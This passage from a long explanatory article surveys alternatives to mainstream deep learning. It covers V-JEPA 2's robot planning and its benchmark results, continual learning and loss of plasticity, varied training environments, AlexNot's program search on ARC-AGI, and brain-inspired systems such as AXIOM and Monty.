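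| P(z_now, a) − z_goal |

The system tries 800 random movements, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the goal, draws 800 more like them, and does this ten times. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that were not in the training data, without collecting any film there. They compared it with Octo, a network that imitates demonstrations and had trained on over a million of them, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which had trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained both rivals further on the same collection of robot recordings. The results below are from the second laboratory, with ten attempts at each task:

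| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a goal | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 succeeded eight times in ten and Cosmos never did, which is too large a difference to be luck, but the training goal may not explain it. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only 80 candidates at a time instead of 800. Speed is an advantage of working with encodings, but a faster computer would reduce it. This was also apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and the team that built V-JEPA 2 did the adapting.

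The robot also had more help than "new laboratory" suggests. For picking and placing, people supplied extra photographs of the object in the gripper and near its destination, and the software switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. This help may be why the robot did better at moving the cup than at just grasping it. Supplying photographs for every stage of a chore would hardly be practical in a home. The researchers also manually tried several camera positions to find one that worked, because the robot's base was often out of the picture and the model then had trouble determining directions.

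### Cooks and impossible events

V-JEPA 2 predicted cooks' next actions better than language-based systems did on Epic-Kitchens-100, a test containing 100 hours of film shot from the cook's viewpoint in 45 kitchens. The system has to name the next action, such as "wash sink", one second before it begins. V-JEPA 2's five best guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, an 8-billion-parameter system that uses a large language model.

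Some of that lead may come from familiarity, because Assran and colleagues favoured YouTube training scenes that resembled the training videos of several benchmarks, including Epic-Kitchens. The model's predictions also became less accurate when it had to predict more than a second ahead.

Another test comes from child psychology. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how researchers hide a glass behind a board and then move the board as if the glass weren't there. Many six-month-olds are surprised. Researchers test a network in a similar way by showing it possible and impossible versions of an event and comparing its prediction errors. *Intuitive Physics Emergence in V-JEPA* discusses a study by Quentin Garrido and colleagues in which V-JEPA's error rose at impossible events, such as an object vanishing. Models that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, did little better than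 chance. The Decoder presented the findings as support for LeCun's case against video generators such as OpenAI's Sora.

The advantage disappeared on a harder version of the test, IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 and the other models all did only slightly better than chance. According to *V-JEPA* (2025), Garrido blamed this partly on the model's memory, which he compared to a goldfish's because the model can handle only a few seconds of video.

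### Scaling a JEPA, and the results of 2026

JEPA is itself a form of deep learning. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer trained by gradient descent, as chatbots are, and its developers scaled it up with more data, a larger model, longer training and higher resolution. The gains so far have been steady but small. Using 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, and increasing the parameters from 300 million to a billion added 1.5 points. Longer training and longer, sharper clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an average of 88.2%. So LeCun disputes what large networks should learn to predict, and a success for JEPA would count against the view that deep learning can't model an untidy world.

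Stability was a more immediate problem. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls these systems "notoriously fragile". In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA, which does without the slow-moving copy of the encoder. In simplified form, it minimises

prediction error + λ × departure from a bell curve

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The software projects the encodings of many inputs onto random directions and checks whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. If every input had the same encoding, all the values would fall on a single point and the penalty would be large, so collapse no longer pays.

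In spring 2026 LeCun's research team published LeWorldModel, an attempt to make world models of this kind easier to train. *Probing LeWM* (2026), an independent test, measured how far the model's predictions drift when each one builds on the last. The task was PushT, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The distance between predicted and true encodings rose from about 0.1 after one step to about 0.8 after ten, on a scale where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated. A robot that looks again after every movement can cope with this drift, but the predictions are too unreliable for planning many steps ahead. Assran and colleagues reported the same weakness in V-JEPA 2.

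LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he now pursues this work at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris company whose team includes developers of several of the methods for preventing collapse. V-JEPA 2 already counts as a world model because it predicts the results of a robot's actions, but it does so only for a few seconds of work at a table.

### Replies from defenders of pixels and text

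Defenders of video generators can reply that the two camps are closer than LeCun suggests, because Cosmos and systems like Genie 3 also compress each frame into a short code and predict the next code. Unlike JEPA's encodings, these codes must contain enough to rebuild the picture, so they keep much useless detail but also detail that turns out to matter. A JEPA encoder might leave out a hairline crack in a plate because the crack did not help it predict anything in training, and a robot that plans with those encodings could not then avoid the crack. Assran and colleagues accept that their robot's abilities depend on what the encoding contains.

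JEPA does not fully solve the problem of the leaf either. V-JEPA 2 predicts a single encoding, which can fall between two possible outcomes and match neither. LeCun's 2022 design included an extra variable to represent such alternatives, but V-JEPA 2 has no equivalent.

Other researchers are trying to make generated video directly useful to robots. The Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes a system from Yilun Du and collaborators that generates video of what might happen before the robot moves. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann, who also works on video models, says the main obstacle is that "pixels don't control a robot". The robot still needs a way to turn the generated video into movements.

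LeCun's idea can also be applied to language models. Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2026), in *VL-JEPA*, built a model that answers questions about pictures by predicting the encoding of the answer instead of its words. "The lamp is off" and "the room went dark" share few words but can have similar encodings, so the model doesn't have to learn every phrasing separately. In a comparison using the same image encoder and data, *VL-JEPA* reports better results than ordinary word-by-word training, with half as many trainable parameters. This is the clearest evidence for LeCun's training goal, because little else differed. However, on four sets of questions the model only matched InstructBLIP and QwenVL, which both date from 2023.

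The progress of language models is the hardest evidence for LeCun to explain away. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* notes that he is well known for arguing that they can't reach even a cat's intelligence. Yet by late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra could steer a simulated humanoid through several household and industrial tasks, and π0.5, which also builds on a language model, had tidied bedrooms and kitchens it had never been in. LeCun can reply that both had trained on pictures as well as text, and that a pile of laundry still confuses them more than it would a cat. But V-JEPA 2's best published result is moving a cup across a table. It used far less robot data than π0.5, which is a point in its favour, but nobody yet knows whether the same method would let a robot complete a whole chore such as the washing-up.

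## Continual learning, symbolic programs and brain-inspired systems as alternatives

V-JEPA 2, π0.5 and nearly all chatbots stop learning when their training ends. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks this is a basic mistake. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal in the world against which its output can be checked. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimated that the skilful use of language makes up about a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn for as long as they run.

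### A world too big to store

Javed and Sutton start from the big world hypothesis, which they set out in a 2024 paper. According to Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, Javed said in an earlier talk that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to act. It has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. For example, a kitchen robot with limited memory should know where its current family keeps the pans and forget where the last family kept theirs, which nobody can arrange before it arrives.

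Javed and Sutton argue that larger computers don't solve the problem, because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to store, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Javed adds in the interview that two equally complex systems can't fully model each other, so an agent among others like it can never fully model its world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent is limited whatever its capacity, because it is embedded in the environment it acts on.

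Even if all this is true, an agent might not need to change its parameters in use. A short rule can cover endlessly many cases. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers they have never seen, without having stored their products. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a rich enough simulation should cope with the real world immediately. It may well be able to learn physics and grammar this way, but not where a particular family keeps its pans. So the disagreement is partly about how much of what an agent needs to know is general, and partly about whether it can write the rest down instead of changing its parameters.

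### Networks that stop learning

Engineers can't simply keep training a network indefinitely. New examples tend to overwrite what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A less familiar problem is loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in several experiments in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*.

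Researchers turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training pictures, and the same network learned the tasks one after another. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy would mean the network was getting worse at learning. The network classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task it was at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some step sizes it was worse.

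In another experiment, a simulated ant with eight joints learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that companies have also used on language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although neither its body nor the floor had changed.

During training, many of the networks' units became dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to anything, and others became near copies of one another. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues give a newer explanation. By the time a failing network starts a new task, its error has lost its curvature in most directions, and downhill steps no longer reduce the error much.

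The remedy of Dohare and colleagues, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit i is:

u_i,new = 0.99 × u_i,old + 0.01 × |h_i| × Σ_k |w_ik|

Here h_i is the unit's output and the w_ik are the parameters that pass it on to units k in the next layer. The software periodically replaces the least useful unit with a new one. The new unit's incoming parameters are random, and its outgoing parameters start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The software protects it from replacement for a while, since a new unit looks useless at first. In one layer of 512 units, the software replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

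Continual backpropagation beat every other method on the ImageNet tasks, and the ant kept improving. In a third test, networks learned picture categories five at a time, up to 100. By the end, an ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, but continual backpropagation removed this gap.

Dohare and colleagues write that deep learning "does not work" where learning must continue, but also that the problem is not intrinsic to deep learning. The second statement fits their results better. An old technique that penalises large parameters also kept the network improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. In a test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. The networks were all small by current standards, and the ImageNet pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels. The messiest setting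 was a version of the ant task in which the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. A systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, so this work doesn't show how much plasticity they would lose.

### Can notes replace new parameters?

Sutton's interviewers at Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, objected that chatbots already store memories about their users and learn from their context. He replied that the parameters never change. That is true, but it rules out learning only if learning is defined as changing parameters. Frieder's contest entry worked out the rules of unfamiliar games using only its context and its own files. GPT-6 Astra, also with fixed parameters, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. Both systems did what Sutton wants a machine to do, at least for the length of a game.

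The weak point is the limited length of the context. Suppose a model can hold a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. An office worker who reads, hears and writes 25,000 words a day would fill that in 30 working days, and a robot's cameras would fill it much sooner. After that the software has to summarise or discard something. Summaries work for facts, such as where the pans are, but they seem much less suitable for skills, because few people could write down how to catch a sliding plate.

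Javed's best example is also about a skill. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A robot seems unlikely to relearn its movements that thoroughly from a file of notes.

A model's parameters can already be updated while it is in use, in a limited way. The hosts mentioned Cursor, which updates its code-completion model based on how people use it. Javed accepted this as continual learning but called it inefficient, because Cursor pools data from a great many users and he wants to teach his own copy something specific. Training the model on a single user's examples with the ordinary method damages its earlier knowledge.

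Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own step size, which the system would also learn. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few parameters that need changing. Javed thinks engineers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, and expects results to get worse before they get better. The eventual target is a trillion parameters running on 20 watts, which he says is impossible with today's hardware. For now, this is a research plan supported by some good small experiments.

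Sutton also said that nobody in the field had built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, but V-JEPA 2 did this in 2025. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. The narrower claim is easier to defend because V-JEPA 2 plans only short sequences of arm movements.

### Many worlds with different rules

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is where agents practise. Developers, they say, mostly give agents more practice under one fixed set of rules, and performance often collapses when the rules change. They distinguish between adding trajectories, tasks and environments. For a household robot, more trajectories would mean more recordings of it loading the same dishwasher. More tasks would mean also asking it to lay the table. More environments would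 mean kitchens that work differently, where the floor is slippery, the camera is mounted on the wrist or the tap turns the other way.

Formally, an environment is a set of rules that determine which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Two environments count as different only if some way of acting would produce different observations or feedback in one than in the other, so a simulator whose code is rewritten but behaves the same is not a new environment. Developers can generate environments by writing programs, which makes the rules easy to control and check, or by using learned world models, which cover more situations but can get the physics wrong.

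This is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which picks practice levels and opponents for an agent by estimating its regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. High regret means the agent has something to learn. The levels grew harder as the agent improved, and Samvelyan tested the trained agent on levels designed by people, including race tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. He also searched for weak spots in an expert football-playing program by varying where the ball and the players started. Even in a single game with fixed rules, the program handled some situations badly, including some involving offside.

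Google DeepMind's AdA (2023) is a more ambitious example. It practised in a huge range of simulated three-dimensional worlds, each with its own rules for what happened when objects touched. In new worlds, it experimented, worked out the rules and improved over a few attempts, about as fast as people did, without any change to its parameters. This challenges Sutton's view that learning in use requires parameters to change. AdA also did better with larger networks and more varied worlds, which is evidence for scaling both.

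The 2025 paper AutoEnv, which shares some authors with the position paper, introduced a system that generates environments cheaply and tested seven language models in 36 of them. The models earned only 12% to 49% of the achievable reward, and any single method of learning from experience helped less as the environments became more varied. Those models are a generation old, but the second finding suggests that variety alone may not be enough.

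Sutton rejects generated worlds as a main source of experience because any program that produces one is tiny compared with reality. Javed asks what synthetic data could teach a drone to fly by echolocation before an expert had worked out how to do it. The hosts reply that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust to real roads. Javed answers that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by hand, and that the agent should do this itself. He is right about the labour, but a simulator can be useful without matching the real world. An agent that has practised in thousands of simulated worlds with different friction may be able to handle a real floor as another variation.

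### AlexNot and the search for the shortest program

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger criticise both main traditions of AI. They argue that hand-written rules fail outside the domain they were written for, and that neural networks need too much training data and generalise poorly beyond it. Their program, AlexNot, uses program induction instead of a neural network. Without being given a puzzle's rule, it searches for a program that explains the examples.

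The best explanation is the one that compresses the data most. In simplified form, the search minimises

total length = length of program + length of the corrections it needs

Take the ARC-AGI puzzle in which yellow fills every area that green closes off. Suppose the grids are 10 by 10 and the example outputs contain 40 yellow squares. Correcting one wrong square takes about 10 bits, roughly 7 to say which of the 100 squares it is and 3 to name one of ten colours. With made-up but plausible program lengths, four candidates compare like this:

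| Program | Its length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 5 bits | 40 squares, 400 bits | 405 bits |
| Turn a black square yellow if all four neighbours are green | 30 bits | 36 squares, 360 bits | 390 bits |
| Fill every area that green closes off | 50 bits | None | 50 bits |
| The same, with an exception for the top left corner | 70 bits | None | 70 bits |

Copying the input is simple but explains nothing. The narrow rule gets only the smallest areas right. The last program fits the examples perfectly, but its exception adds 20 bits and saves none. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, it is about a million times less likely than the one above it. This preference for shorter programs is how the method can generalise from three or four examples, where a network would have almost nothing to fit.

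The hard part is finding the right program among all the possible ones. With 50 basic operations, there are about 6 million four-step programs and 39 trillion eight-step ones. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which alters promising programs and keeps the better versions. Pattern-matchers based on ideas such as counting, movement and sameness guide the search. In this puzzle, one might detect that only black squares change and direct the search towards a fill. ARC-AGI-2 deliberately makes the search harder by combining two or more rules in most of its puzzles.

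AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-placed entry in the 2025 contest scored about the same on hidden puzzles, at more than 5,000 times the cost. Combined with the neural network that won that contest, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The network had won with 24.03%, though perhaps on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain. The higher score still suggests that the two systems solved partly different puzzles.

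Small neural networks can be cheap too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half AlexNot's score. But another small network scored well above AlexNot in the 2026 contest, and the winner scored far higher still. AlexNot's result is impressive for its low cost and readable reasoning, and Case and Danger don't claim more than that. They say the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI.

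A version of AlexNot recovered known equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business, the messiest data in the tests. These data are closer to the real world than coloured grids are, but someone had already chosen what to measure, which a kitchen robot has to do for itself.

### AXIOM and Monty

Brain-inspired systems begin with the complaint that deep learning needs far more experience than animals do. One such approach is active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain how brains work. An agent keeps a probability model of its surroundings and chooses actions for two reasons:

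value of an action = expected reward + expected information

An agent that is unsure what a red block does therefore has a reason to touch one, even if it expects no reward.

AXIOM, which Conor Heins and colleagues at the company VERSES introduced in 2025, applies this to simple video games. It divides the picture into objects, sorts them into types and describes their movement with a library of linear rules. One rule might describe a ball in flight, and another its bounce off a paddle. When no rule explains an event, AXIOM adds a new one, often after a single example. It periodically merges similar rules. AXIOM learns as it plays, without gradient descent.

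Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games, with 10,000 steps of practice in each. It did as well as or better than two leading deep learning systems in every game. It had under two million parameters, while DreamerV3, one of the two, had about 420 million. But the researchers designed the games themselves, using a few plainly coloured shapes, which suit a system that looks for objects. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. The next version of Dreamer found diamonds in Minecraft, a far messier world than any AXIOM has mastered.

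The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, copies the brain's structure more closely. Hawkins thinks the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects as a sense organ moves over them. In Monty, the project's software, each module senses a small patch of an object and records what it finds and where. To recognise a mug, a module keeps a list of possible objects and orientations, moves its sensor and checks whether each possibility matches what the sensor finds. It drops any that would put a handle where the sensor finds a smooth side. Several modules can vote to reach an answer sooner.

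In 2025 the team tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. It learned each object from 14 orientations and could usually recognise it in new orientations. It could also learn new objects without forgetting old ones, because it keeps a separate model of each. Learning took orders of magnitude less computing than training a comparable image network. However, an image network learns to recognise mugs in general, while Monty learned only these particular objects, and it didn't have to pick any of them up. It made many more mistakes when it viewed real objects through an iPad's camera. Its method also relies on objects keeping their shape, unlike laundry.

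### Which ideas large models have absorbed

More varied training has the best evidence of the four, because the same pattern turned up in image recognition, in π0.5's unfamiliar homes and in AdA's simulated worlds. It also departs least from current methods, since a company can add environments to its reinforcement learning without changing the network.

Symbolic programs have had the most visible success, but mostly inside large models. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote that deep learning was not enough and proposed adding a search for programs. Zeng and colleagues showed that they were right that programs would help, using a rule-writing harness on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The language model in that harness wrote the programs itself, so it largely replaced the specialised search that symbolic AI researchers had worked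 on for decades.

Symbolic programs are also being used to model scientific data. In *Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics*, Druga (2026) had coding agents write simulation programs, test them against measurements and revise them. This approach had the lowest error of the learned methods compared on 9 of 20 physical datasets. Another method had lower error on the other 11, so readable programs don't always predict best. But people could read three of the programs and identify the physics in them, which they can't do with an ordinary neural network.

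Large models handle only the part of continual learning that fits in notes and context. Methods for the rest have solid evidence in small networks but none yet at the scale of a chatbot. AXIOM and Monty have the narrowest evidence, and neither has changed how companies build large models. They may still be useful where data are inherently scarce. For example, a robot can't learn the exact shape of one family's mug from any amount of web text. A system that could learn it from a few looks, without forgetting other objects, would be worth adding to a larger system.
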